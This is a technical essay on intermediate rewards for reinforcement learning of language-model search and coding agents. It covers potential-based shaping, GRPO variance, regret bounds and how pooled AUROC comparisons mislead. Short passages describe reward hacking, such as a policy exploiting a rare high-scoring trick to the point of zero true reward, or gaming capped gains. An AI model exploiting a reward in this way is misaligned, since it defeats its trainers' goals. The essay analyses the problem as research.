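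Averaging the gains per turn or pooling them across questions can also mislead. A per-turn average divides the total by the number of turns, so a total of 1.79 becomes 0.90 over two searches and 0.30 over six. If failed trajectories are longer, the average can show a gap even when the totals are equal. When questions are pooled, Φ₀ varies. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 gives a total of 0.17, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.05 gives 3.91, yet the agent will usually answer the first question correctly and the second incorrectly. With enough such questions, the pooled gap could be negative.

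The gains in IG-Search do not telescope, because each one subtracts the gold answer's log-probability given random documents instead of its log-probability after the previous search. But the last search's gain still includes the gold answer's log-probability shortly before the agent answers, so some of the built-in connection to correctness remains.

InfoPO scores a different piece of text at every turn, so the gains do not cancel when summed, and its formula does not include the gold answer. A gap between correct and incorrect trajectories would therefore be more informative under InfoPO. However, most InfoPO gains are positive, so their total tends to grow with the number of turns, and a difference in totals partly reflects a difference in length.

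### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a trainer can add without changing the best policy. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next must have the form

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. They also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change can make a worse policy look best unless the trainer knows more about the environment.

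The reason is again that the shaping terms telescope. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives their discounted total over T steps as γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(initial state). In an endless task with γ below 1, the first term goes to zero, and the second depends only on the starting state. But a search agent's attempts end, and its trainers usually set γ to 1, so the first term does not shrink. To keep the guarantee, the trainer has to give every finished trajectory the same potential, normally zero.

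Some learners keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that giving these learners a potential-based shaping reward produces the same updates as adding the potential to their initial estimates.

Xie and colleagues apply the theorem to TIPS by treating each turn as one step. With a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards from turn k to the end add up to −αΦₖ₋₁. This sum depends only on the context before turn k, so shaping doesn't change which action is best in that turn.

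The table shows the shaping rewards for two trajectories on the same question, with α set to 1 for simplicity.

| Trajectory | First search | Second search | Answer turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second search raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Second search leaves the probability at 0.15 | 0.41 | 0 | 1.90 | 2.30 |

The shaping reward at the answer turn brings the total for every trajectory on a question to −Φ₀, whether or not the answer is correct. Within a question, the gap in total shaping between correct and incorrect trajectories is therefore zero, and the AUROC is 0.5. Across questions, the total is larger when the question is harder. It is 0.69 if the model initially gives the gold answer a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if that probability is 0.01. A comparison that pools questions would therefore tend to favor incorrect trajectories.

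A reward cannot have both the guarantee and total shaping that differs between trajectories for the same question. Shaping that meets the guarantee can only move credit between turns, and even this may make no difference. A perfect critic (the network that predicts future reward in TIPS) would include the offset −αΦₖ₋₁ in its prediction, so the offset would cancel and every advantage would be the same as without shaping. If TIPS helps, it must be because the critic is imperfect or because the reward used in practice differs from the one in the theorem.

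One possible difference is the final potential. Subtracting a constant from Φ can make the final potential zero for every trajectory only if all trajectories end with the same potential, although Xie and colleagues write that it always can. In the table, the potentials before the answer are −0.51 and −1.90. Adding 0.51 to both would turn the first into 0 but the second into −1.39, and it would not change any reward, because the rewards are differences. The trainer instead has to cancel the remaining potential with a reward in the answer turn.

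Xie and colleagues also describe a variant that rewards a turn only for raising the potential above its previous maximum. Their argument that this also preserves the best policy fails, because the total reward then depends on the highest potential the trajectory reaches, which depends on what the agent does.

### Changes that remove the guarantee

In IGPO, the search turns receive gains and the answer turn receives only the outcome reward. The gains then add up to Φₙ − Φ₀, so the agent earns a bonus for ending its searches with high confidence in the gold answer.

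This can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe search, which always leaves it with a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a risky one, which leaves it with a 95% chance half the time and a 10% chance otherwise. The risky search leads to more correct answers, 52.5% on average. But suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.22 times the logarithmic gain. Leaving out the starting value, which is the same for both, the safe search earns 0.50 + 0.22 × log 0.50 = 0.35 on average, and the risky one earns 0.27. The logarithm penalizes the bad outcome so heavily that the agent should choose the search that leads to fewer correct answers. If the reward used plain differences in probability instead, the risky search would still have the higher average reward.

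Group normalization removes the guarantee in another way. It subtracts the group's mean gain from every turn, so each extra search deducts that mean from the agent's total. If the mean is 0.25, an agent that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.60 in two searches gets a total of 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, while one that makes the same increase in four searches gets 0.50 − 1.00 = −0.50. This favors short trajectories whenever the average gain is positive. Normalizing gains and outcomes separately also changes their relative weight from question to question.

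Capping the gains can give an agent a positive total reward for returning to where it started. With a cap of 3 in either direction, a single fall of 5 in the log-probability gives a reward of −3, and five rises of 1 then give a total of 5. The log-probability is back at its starting value, but the agent has a net reward of 2.

A method that loses the guarantee may still train well. The converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved shows only that such a method can go wrong in some environments, and question answering with a search tool may not be one of them.

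Wang and colleagues offer a different theoretical argument for IGPO, based on "snowball error", the uncertainty about the thinking behind the agent's writing that builds up over turns. They argue that high information gain keeps this uncertainty low, but they assume this link rather than prove it. They then use a result that the final error rate has a lower bound that rises with the snowball error. Reducing the snowball error lowers this bound, but does not guarantee that the actual error rate falls.

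### Information as a condition for success

Kong and colleagues prove two theorems about InfoPO. Both use *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats if both answers are equally likely.

The first theorem concerns a reward that compares the probability of the agent's next action given the actual feedback with its average probability over all the feedback that might have come back. The expected value of this reward for a turn equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, given the history so far. The reward used in training is slightly different, because it uses a fixed placeholder instead of the average and divides by the length of the action.

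The placeholder can make uninformative feedback look informative. Suppose a tool always returns "Form opened", after which the agent fills in the form 90% of the time and gives up 10% of the time. If it saw the placeholder instead, it would fill in the form 10% of the time and give up 90% of the time. The feedback is predictable, so the mutual information is zero, but the average reward before dividing by length is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9 = 1.76.

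For the second theorem, suppose that a user wants one of M equally likely things, such as one of eight flights, and the agent has to find out which. If the agent's error rate is at most δ, the theorem states that

expected total gain ≥ log M − h(δ) − δ × log(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ). With eight flights and an error rate of 5%, the bound is 2.08 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 1.78 nats. Two yes-or-no answers carry at most 1.39 nats, so they are not enough. Three can carry 2.08.

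The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result. It implies that if an agent has a 5% error rate, its actions must contain at least 1.78 nats of information about which flight the user wants. The agent cannot see what the user wants, so that information has to come from the feedback.

However, the last step of the proof has a gap. InfoPO credits feedback only for its effect on the next action, and Kong and colleagues drop a term for the effect of earlier feedback. Suppose that the user names the flight immediately, and the agent asks a routine question that it would have asked anyway and then books the right flight. The user's first reply earns no credit on the first turn because it did not affect the next action. By the time of the booking, the reply is part of the history, so the later turn gets no credit for it either. The agent always succeeds with a total gain of zero, even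 though the theorem requires 2.08.

The bound holds if each action fully reflects the feedback just before it. Agents that reason in writing may nearly meet this condition, because they often restate what they have just learned and InfoPO scores that reasoning along with the action.

Even then, the theorem shows only that information is necessary for success, not sufficient. For example, an agent that learned exactly which flight the user wants but always booked the next one on the list would never succeed, even though its actions would contain the full 2.08 nats. The bound also applies to the average over all trajectories, including failures, so it does not predict that successful trajectories will have higher gains than failed ones, which would have to be established empirically.

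### Variance within a group

GRPO learns from differences between trajectories in a group. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use this to work out when an added reward can help. If O is the outcome reward, S is the added score for the trajectory and β is its weight, the variance within the group is

Var(O + βS) = Var(O) + β² Var(S) + 2β Cov(O, S)

If every attempt fails, only β² Var(S) remains. The added score can help such a group only if some attempts score higher than others. Li and Shi argue that penalties for mistakes a program can check, such as phoning someone outside business hours, meet this condition more reliably than rewards for progress. On a hard task, every attempt may fail to make progress, but some will usually make mistakes that others avoid.

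The covariance term equals P(1 − P) times the discriminative gap within the group. The gap is undefined in a group where every attempt fails, because there are no correct trajectories to compare. Any gap measured within questions therefore comes from groups with both correct and incorrect trajectories, where the outcome reward already provides something to learn from. Such a gap is not direct evidence about the groups where every attempt fails, which most need another reward.

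A signal can also be useful without any gap between correct and incorrect trajectories. Li and Shi penalized destructive commands in a set of shell tasks. Adding the penalty to outcome-only training reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while the success rate stayed around 10%. The penalty targeted behavior that the outcome reward ignores, so there was no reason to expect it to predict success well.

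The variance formula also shows a limitation of the shaping guarantee. Shaping with a final potential of zero adds the same total to every trajectory, so it adds no variance to the totals. Ordinary GRPO uses only the totals, so this shaping cannot help it learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

Reward variance alone doesn't guarantee a useful signal, though. When every trajectory in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels β, the weight on the added scores. Added scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 would produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a tiny random difference would affect training as strongly as a real one.

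### Step rewards already inside GRPO

GRPO assigns some credit to individual steps even without intermediate rewards. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when several trajectories begin with the same tokens, GRPO in effect gives those tokens the average outcome reward of those trajectories.

Suppose that in the group that earned 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful trajectory and one of the failures start with the same query. Their advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, so the average advantage for the shared query is 0.58. A step reward of 0.5, the success rate after that query, would produce the same advantage. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight and that the trainer makes one update per batch.

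Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They also found that the update counts a shared opening once for every trajectory that contains it. If many failures and one success start the same way, training can make that opening, and therefore the successful trajectory, less likely. They added a normalizing factor to correct this.

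Like tree methods, these implicit step rewards only redistribute the outcome reward, so they do not help when every attempt fails. They also require the openings to match token for token, so two differently worded queries for the same article would not count as a shared opening. But they make training on outcomes alone a stronger baseline for credit assignment than one would expect from its single advantage per trajectory.

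### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward can put every answer in the right order and still be slow to train on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that score complete answers. The paper defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs the reward model puts in the right order. For pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, this equals AUROC, apart from ties. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores over answers the current policy is likely to write.

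The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a proven lower bound proportional to the −1/3 power of the reward's variance across the policy's outputs. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. Training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, while a model that ranks nearly every pair of outputs wrongly can still allow fast training if it scores one good output far above all the others.

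The proofs assume exact gradients and very small updates, and the comparison between reward models also assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, Razin and colleagues shrank the differences between the scores that a perfectly accurate reward gave to answers, without changing the order of the scores. The policy improved more slowly with this compressed reward than with learned reward models that correctly ordered only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The compressed reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31–0.63 for the learned ones. Across the small set of reward models they tested, the improvement in the true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy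 had the highest correlation with the improvement, at 0.94.

These results do not carry over directly to GRPO, which enlarges small differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. They do show that a high AUROC is weak evidence of how fast a policy will learn, because AUROC does not measure the distance between scores. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. A test on old logs should therefore report how much the signal varies within each question, and repeat the measurement on trajectories from the policy that will be trained.

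### Small errors and large regret

Training on a reward signal changes what the agent does, so a signal that is almost always right on logged data can still lead to large *regret*. Regret is the true reward that an agent loses by optimizing a substitute instead.

Suppose a log contains 500 correct trajectories, each with a signal of 1, and 499 incorrect ones with a signal of 0. In the remaining incorrect trajectory, the agent happened to find a trick that gives a signal of 2. The AUROC is 0.998, and the signal differs from the true reward in one trajectory out of 1,000. But a policy that learns to maximize the signal will use the trick every time, and its true reward will be 0.

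Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that accuracy on a test set applies only to the distribution the set came from, and that optimizing a reward always changes the distribution. Average error can mislead even without this shift. A reward that is very small everywhere is numerically close to its own negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues give a condition under which close agreement does limit regret. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes any potential-based shaping from two rewards and then computes the correlation ρ between what remains. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Adding potential-based shaping to the outcome reward produces a reward at distance 0 from the original, even if their values at individual turns differ greatly. A weak turn-by-turn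 correlation between a shaped reward and the outcome is therefore not evidence that the shaped reward promotes the wrong goal.

For policies that are optimal under each reward, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how poorly the test data cover the behavior of the optimized policies. If such a policy makes a certain kind of move 50% of the time and that move accounts for 0.1% of the data, K is at least 500. The bound is very loose even with perfect coverage. With K = 1, rewards of typical size 1 and γ = 0.9, it guarantees a regret below 1 only if the correlation is above 0.9999. With K = 500, the correlation must be within about 3 parts in 10 billion of 1.

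Other work also finds that coverage is essential. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that when a system picks from a model's sampled answers, a small average reward error is not enough unless the model is reasonably likely to produce good answers. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a rule that takes the highest-scoring action with a more cautious rule that allows for poor coverage. The cautious rule does not need data covering every policy the learner might choose, but it requires a limit on the reward model's error to be known in advance, and a worst-case limit may be too crude to be useful.

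EPIC is awkward to apply to search agents because, to remove shaping, it samples the states before and after a move independently. This could pair a transcript about John Wayne Gacy with one about the Eiffel Tower, as if a single search led from one to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that such sampling tests learned rewards on inputs unlike their training data, where they are inaccurate. It proposes a distance that accounts for which moves the environment allows.

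Skalse and colleagues show that, within a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping, positive scaling, and changes that preserve the average reward of every action in every state. Their STARC distances are unaffected by these differences and give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Under their definition of regret, which covers all pairs of policies and not just optimal ones, EPIC provides neither bound.

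Computing an exact STARC distance requires knowing how the environment responds to every action in every state. For a search agent, that would include every possible transcript and every page a query might return. Logs from one policy contain only a tiny and unrepresentative part of this, so regret can be large even when the signal closely agrees with success on those logs. A better test would add trajectories from policies already trained to increase the signal, because the data have to cover how those policies behave.

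## Comparing the signal on correct and incorrect trajectories

A comparison on logged trajectories can show whether a signal carries any information about success, but it cannot rule out large regret. The result depends heavily on which trajectories are in each group. If the correct and incorrect trajectories also differ in question, length or source, a signal can have a large gap between the groups and a high AUROC without distinguishing correct from incorrect attempts at any single question.

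### Total gain and outcome in CIGPO

Dou tested CIGPO on HotpotQA, with an agent that had up to three turns to choose and read passages from a fixed pool. At each of four checkpoints, 50 training steps apart, the policy answered the same 1,000 questions once. Dou pooled the 3,972 usable trajectories and grouped them by outcome, counting an answer as correct if its word overlap with the gold answer was above 0.5. The last column of the table is the mean total gain divided by the mean number of turns.

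| Outcome | Trajectories | Mean total gain | Mean turns | Gain per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Wrong, valid format | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Broken format | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Among properly formatted answers, the mean gain rises with answer quality. Trajectories with broken formatting, such as a missing answer tag, have a higher mean gain than properly formatted wrong answers, even though they receive the lowest possible outcome reward, −2. Dou suggests that finding evidence and formatting an answer are partly separate. Length may also contribute, because these trajectories use the most turns and have the lowest gain per turn.

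The gap depends on what counts as incorrect. It is 1.96 when only wrong answers in a valid format count, 1.70 when answers in a broken format are added, and 1.54 when partly correct answers are added as well. Length explains little of the 1.96, since correct trajectories had about 15% more turns than wrong ones but 93% more gain.

Dou gives the means without standard deviations, so we can't tell how well the gains separate the two groups. If the gains in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a gap of 1.96 would give an AUROC of 0.76. The AUROC would be 0.61 with a standard deviation of 5, and 0.56 with 10. The gap is probably not due to chance, because even with a standard deviation of 10 its standard error would be about 0.4, or about 0.7 if the four trajectories for each question were so alike that they counted as one. But two means can differ by several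 standard errors even when the groups overlap almost completely.

The scale of the gains is also unclear. The average raw gain of a single turn is about 8, which is hard to reconcile with totals of 2 to 4 over one or two turns unless the gains in training and testing were very different.

Dou also warns that higher gains may reflect easier questions instead of better reading. This is the most serious problem with the comparison.

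### Easy and hard questions in one pool

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of two questions. On question A, nine attempts succeed, and all ten have a total gain of 4. On question B, one attempt succeeds, and all ten have a total gain of 2. When the attempts are pooled across both questions, the correct group contains nine 4s and one 2, for a mean of 3.8, and the incorrect group contains one 4 and nine 2s, for a mean of 2.2. The gap between the means is 1.6.

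Pairing each correct trajectory with each incorrect one gives 100 pairs. The correct trajectory has the higher gain in 81 pairs and the lower gain in 1, and the other 18 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within each question, however, every trajectory has the same gain, so the gap is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. Most readers would take the pooled AUROC as strong evidence for the signal, although it reflects only differences in gain between questions.

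Because GRPO compares only attempts at the same question, these gains would have no effect on training, despite their pooled AUROC of 0.90.

Pooling attempts across questions can also make a good signal look bad. Suppose that on question A the nine correct attempts score 3 and the one incorrect attempt scores 2, while on question B the one correct attempt scores 7 and the nine incorrect attempts score 6. Within each question, the signal scores every correct attempt above every incorrect one. Yet the correct attempt has the higher score in only 19 of the 100 pooled pairs, for an AUROC of 0.19, and the pooled gap in mean score is −2.2.

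With equal numbers of attempts per question, the pooled gap splits exactly into two parts:

gap = (average covariance within questions + covariance between questions) / (P(1 − P))

Here P is the overall success rate. The within-question covariance measures whether better attempts at a question have higher signals, and the between-question covariance measures whether questions with higher success rates have higher average signals. In the example where the signal is constant within each question, the within-question part is 0, the between-question part is 0.4 and P is 0.5, which gives 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6.

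Dou's gap of 1.96 could come entirely from differences between questions. If half the questions had a 90% success rate and half had a 10% success rate, a difference of 2.45 between the two groups' mean gains would produce the whole gap. Single-turn gains in CIGPO vary widely enough to make such a difference plausible. The data are not enough to determine whether this explains the gap, because each checkpoint supplies only one attempt per question, so comparing attempts at the same question would mean comparing different versions of the policy.

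Pooling the checkpoints is a smaller concern because the share of correct answers rose only from 42% at the first checkpoint to 51% at the last. If the mean gain had also risen steadily by 1 over that period, the two increases together would have added about 0.05 to the gap between correct trajectories and all others.

### A gap that widens during training

In *IG-Search*, the mean gain per search was higher on correct trajectories than on incorrect ones throughout 200 training steps, and the difference grew. The paper concludes that the signal reliably separates effective queries from ineffective ones.

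The wider gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because the average gain over all searches also rose, from about 0.15 to 0.61 nats per answer token. If every gain had quadrupled, the gap would have quadrupled too, and the AUROC would have stayed the same.

The share of questions on which all five attempts failed also changed, from about 58% at the first step to about 10% by step 200. Many of the incorrect trajectories in the early comparison therefore came from questions with no correct trajectory to compare them with.

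Question difficulty can widen or narrow this gap. When the agent in *IG-Search* looks up the capital of France, which the model already knows, the gain is only 0.13. Such questions produce correct trajectories with small gains, which narrows the pooled gap. Questions that the model can answer only after finding the right page widen the gap, because a successful search leads to both a large gain and a correct answer. The net effect depends on the mix of questions in the batch.

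Averaging over searches also mixes the quality of searches with their number. On questions that need one fact, the trained agent's first search had a mean gain of 1.18 and its second a mean gain of 0.24, so adding a typical second search to a typical first one would lower a trajectory's average from 1.18 to 0.71. If incorrect trajectories contained more searches, they would have a lower average even if their first and second searches were as good as those in correct trajectories. *IG-Search* reports gains by position only for all trajectories together. Reporting them separately for correct and incorrect trajectories would remove this problem.

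The gains also vary widely around their means. At step 200, the mean was 0.58, but about 20% of gains exceeded the clipping threshold of 3 in absolute value, nearly all of them positive, and about 27% were below −0.5. These figures imply a standard deviation of at least 1.2. If gains were normally distributed with that much spread, a difference of half a nat between the mean gains of single searches on correct and incorrect trajectories would give an AUROC of about 0.61 at most.

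Finally, the same policy writes the queries and assigns the probabilities, so the gap could widen because the queries improved or because the model became better at using the documents. *IG-Search* also reports the share of searches that returned a document containing the gold answer, a measure that does not depend on the model's probabilities. This share was consistently higher than under two methods without the step-level reward. This suggests that the queries improved, but it does not show how much of the wider gap came from them.

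### Human demonstrations and robot attempts

A comparison can also go wrong when different actors produced the successes and the failures. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward for robot arms that handle objects on a table. A model uses recent camera frames and a written instruction to predict how the scene would change over half a second if the task were going well. The reward is high when the actual change is similar in direction and size to the predicted change, as measured in the model's internal representation of the images. The model learned only from positive demonstrations.

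Dream2Reward was tested on 400 trajectories from four tasks, half of them human demonstrations and half attempts by a trained robot policy. Each trajectory's score was its mean reward. Dream2Reward had an AUROC of 0.95 and a gap between successes and failures of 0.376 after rescaling to a range of 0 to 1. ROBOMETER, a reward model that estimates progress, had an AUROC of 0.93 and a gap of 0.253. Robo-Dopamine, another progress-based model, had an AUROC of 0.41 and a gap of −0.107, so it tended to score failures higher than successes.

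All 200 human demonstrations succeeded, but only 34 of the 200 robot attempts did. A score that gave 1 to every human demonstration and 0 to every robot attempt would reach an AUROC of (200 + 34 × 0.5) / 234 = 0.93 without distinguishing successful robot attempts from failed ones. ROBOMETER has the same AUROC, and Dream2Reward's is close.

During training, the reward has to separate the policy's own successes from its own failures, so the relevant AUROC is the one among the robot's attempts. The pooled AUROC still sets a lower limit on it. For Dream2Reward, if every human demonstration outscored every failure, a pooled AUROC of 0.95 would require an AUROC of about 0.66 among the robot's attempts. If some demonstrations scored below failures, it would have to be higher. The same calculation gives a lower limit of about 0.52 for ROBOMETER.

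The results for the separate parts of the reward could have a similar explanation. The size of the movement alone gives an AUROC of 0.92, as does the direction alone. People operating a robot may move it at a different pace from a trained policy, whether or not the task succeeds.

A control experiment shows how much pooling can distort the AUROC. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues evaluated another score from the same trained model, based on how well the model accounts for the observed images. Its pooled AUROC was 0.458, which makes the score look almost uninformative. But its average AUROC within the four tasks was 0.273, so it tended to rank failures above successes within a task. Reversing the score would have raised that average to 0.727.

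Their analysis of a separate set of rated robot trajectories avoids some of these problems. It uses only steps with below-median rewards and computes an AUROC within each of 40 tasks, so pooling easy tasks with hard ones cannot inflate the results. The lowest AUROC on any task was 0.661 for Dream2Reward, 0.580 for ROBOMETER and 0.333 for Robo-Dopamine. These figures are much lower than 0.95, though they describe single steps instead of whole trajectories.

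### Success rates by decile

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, used more of the information in the scores. They trained agents on simulated shops, banks and other websites whose databases the trainer can inspect. Their progress score is the weighted share of a task's conditions that the agent has met, such as visiting a required page or creating the right record. They compared it with a surface reward for visible activity, such as clicks and form edits, and with a language-model judge that rates progress from the displayed pages.

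The comparison used trajectories from partially trained policies on held-out tasks and measured the success rate in each tenth of the scores. With the database score, the success rate rose steadily from the lowest tenth to the highest. The surface and judge rewards gave high scores to many failed trajectories. The database score was also close to calibrated. For example, trajectories with a final score of 0.7 succeeded about 70% of the time.

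Success rates by decile show where in its range a signal is wrong, which a single AUROC does not. Failed trajectories with high scores matter most for training, because the policy moves toward whatever scores highly. To measure these failures, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also computed the share of trajectories with a final score above 0.8 that failed.

Some of the database score's advantage comes from how it was built. Its conditions come from the same rule that decides whether the task succeeded, while the surface reward and the judge had no access to the database. This is a good reason to use the database score where one is available, but it makes a high AUROC much less surprising than it would be for a signal built without the success rule.

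The calibration result is odd for a related reason. The conditions are described as necessary for the task, so a finished trajectory that still lacks one has failed, and a final score of 0.7 should go with a success rate of 0%. For the success rate to be 70%, some conditions must be optional or must stop holding after they have served their purpose, like a form field that clears on submission.

The deciles and the calibration curve also use the score at the end of the trajectory. An intermediate reward has to be informative earlier, when the outcome is not yet decided.

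### Unfinished trajectories

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before a coding agent finished, whether it would succeed. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests for the solution. A judge model scored each unfinished trajectory against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as whether the agent had located the relevant code. In the training experiment, they stopped the agent after 40 turns and scored its work to that point. A stronger model had written a rubric for each task from earlier attempts.

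The comparison used only attempts at the same task, which removes task difficulty as a confound. Across 21,938 pairs with different final rewards, the attempt with the higher final reward also had the higher rubric score 60.9% of the time. This rate varied between 53.9% and 70.1% during training. It is close to a within-question AUROC, except that ties in the rubric score count as errors instead of as half correct. If 6% of the pairs were ties, for example, counting them as half correct would raise the figure to 63.9%.

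Even a perfect predictor could not reach 100% agreement, so 60.9% is less poor than it looks next to 0.95. The value of an unfinished trajectory is its probability of success, but whether a single completion succeeds depends partly on chance. Suppose that two unfinished trajectories have success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. The better one succeeds and the worse one fails 42% of the time, and the reverse happens 12% of the time. A predictor that knew both probabilities would therefore agree with the final result in 42 of every 54 pairs with different outcomes, or 78%. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the limit would be 60%.

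The judge may therefore be close to the best possible or far from it, depending on how much the attempts really differ after 40 turns. Completing each unfinished trajectory several times would show which, but it would take considerable computation. Yao and colleagues recognize the problem, and in their search experiments they report how often the attempt selected by the score goes on to solve the task rather than accuracy for single prefixes.

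They also report higher agreement on older data. After they fitted the rubric weights to 13,639 pairs, agreement on 3,410 other pairs rose from 66.4% to 72.9%. But the two sets of pairs share trajectories. If the fitting data show that attempt A did better than B, and B better than C, they already imply that A did better than C. The lower figure of 60.9% comes from trajectories that the policy generated during training. The shared trajectories and the changes in the policy could both have contributed to the drop, so agreement on older data may be a poor guide to agreement during training.

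### Trajectories of different lengths

The rubric scores are comparable only between attempts at the same task and stage. Yao and colleagues require the score to equal the true probability of success plus an offset:

score = probability of success + b

The offset b can be any number, as long as it is the same for every trajectory in the group, because it cancels when the trainer subtracts the group's mean. But the offset can change between stages, so it doesn't cancel when scores from different stages are compared. Suppose a trajectory has a 50% chance of success at turn 20, with an offset of 0.3, and a 70% chance at turn 40, with an offset of −0.1. Its score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 even though its chance of success has risen. A trainer that rewarded changes in this score would penalize the improvement. The search procedure avoids this by scoring a trajectory and its continuations under the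 same rubric.

Long trajectories also came disproportionately from hard tasks. In the search experiments with the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, all the candidate attempts were still unfinished at turn 20 on 453 of the 500 tasks, and at turn 80 on 110. The attempts that the method selected solved 62.9% of the 453 tasks and 45.5% of the 110. In a pool of tasks like these, a signal that only counted turns would therefore tend to distinguish correct from incorrect trajectories.

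Trajectory length affects both averages over turns and totals of mostly positive gains. A reward for visible activity, like the surface reward on the simulated websites, increases with every click.

Comparing all trajectories after the same turn avoids a bias that arises when comparing only trajectories with the same total number of turns. An agent may finish early because its first search was good, so trajectories with a very good first search will be underrepresented among those with three turns, and a comparison within that group can hide a real benefit. The gain from the first search, for example, can be compared across all trajectories that contain a search, regardless of their length.

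A simpler check is whether the signal mainly tracks elapsed time. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues divided each reward and the elapsed time into ten bins and measured the mutual information between them. It was 0.011 nats for Dream2Reward, 0.042 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.083 for ROBOMETER, out of a possible 2.3. Elapsed time therefore explains little of the variation in any of the three rewards at the level of single steps.

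### Lucky answers and informative failures

Sorting trajectories by their final answers also puts some bad reasoning in the correct group. Suppose an agent reasons soundly on half of its attempts and guesses on the other half, and that all of the sound attempts and half of the guesses are correct. Out of 100 attempts, 75 are correct, including 25 lucky guesses, and 25 are incorrect. A signal that identified sound reasoning perfectly, scoring sound attempts 1 and guesses 0, would have an AUROC of (50 + 25 × 0.5) / 75 = 0.83. A signal that merely detected which guesses would be right could have a higher AUROC. Telling these two signals apart requires labels for the individual steps.

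Good steps in failed trajectories also narrow the gap. In one example from *IG-Search*, an agent had to name the director of the film that won the Academy Award for Best Picture for 1994. Its first search earned a gain of 1.58 by finding a page stating that *Forrest Gump*, directed by Robert Zemeckis, had won. After a second search, the agent named the producer instead. Another attempt also answered incorrectly after two vague searches, the first of which earned a gain of 0.08.

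A trainer would want the gain of 1.58 from an intermediate reward, but it raises the mean of the incorrect group and makes the signal look worse in a comparison of correct and incorrect trajectories. The best intermediate reward may therefore have a smaller gap between the two groups than a worse one.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) introduced CoVo, a reward based on the model's agreement with itself, and tracks how the model's preferences among candidate answers change during a solution. In correct solutions, the intermediate steps tend to favor the final answer, with few shifts toward other candidates. Incorrect solutions tend to waver more. Measuring these preferences does not require a gold answer, so the difference is not built into the definition, as part of the gap in IGPO is. But a model may also settle quickly on easy questions, so curves pooled across questions have the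 same difficulty confound. A model with a firm misconception can also favor the same wrong answer from the first step to the last.

### What a sound comparison would report

The most useful addition would be an AUROC within each question. A researcher could sample 16 attempts per question from one version of the policy, keep the questions with both correct and incorrect attempts, and average their AUROCs, giving each question equal weight. Pooling the within-question pairs of correct and incorrect attempts would give more weight to some questions than others, because a question with eight successes has 64 pairs and a question with one success has only 15.

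The report should include the uncertainty of this average. With eight correct and eight incorrect attempts, an uninformative signal has an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.15, so the result from a single question is weak evidence. Averaging over 100 such questions reduces the standard error to about 0.015. Researchers should estimate the standard error from the data by resampling whole questions, because pairs from the same question share trajectories. For instance, treating the 21,938 pairs from the coding agents as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

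Calibration matters if the score will be used as a probability, but it should also be measured separately for each question. In the two-question example, a scorer that gave 0.9 to every attempt at question A and 0.1 to every attempt at question B would be perfectly calibrated and have a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but it would not help in choosing between attempts at the same question.

An evaluation should compare the signal under test with simple alternatives, such as the number of turns, the probability of the gold answer before any search, and the source of the trajectory if there is more than one. Dream2Reward's AUROC of 0.95 is much less impressive given that knowing only whether a person or a policy controlled the robot gives 0.93. Reporting the signal separately at each turn would show whether it still distinguishes correct from incorrect trajectories after the same number of turns.

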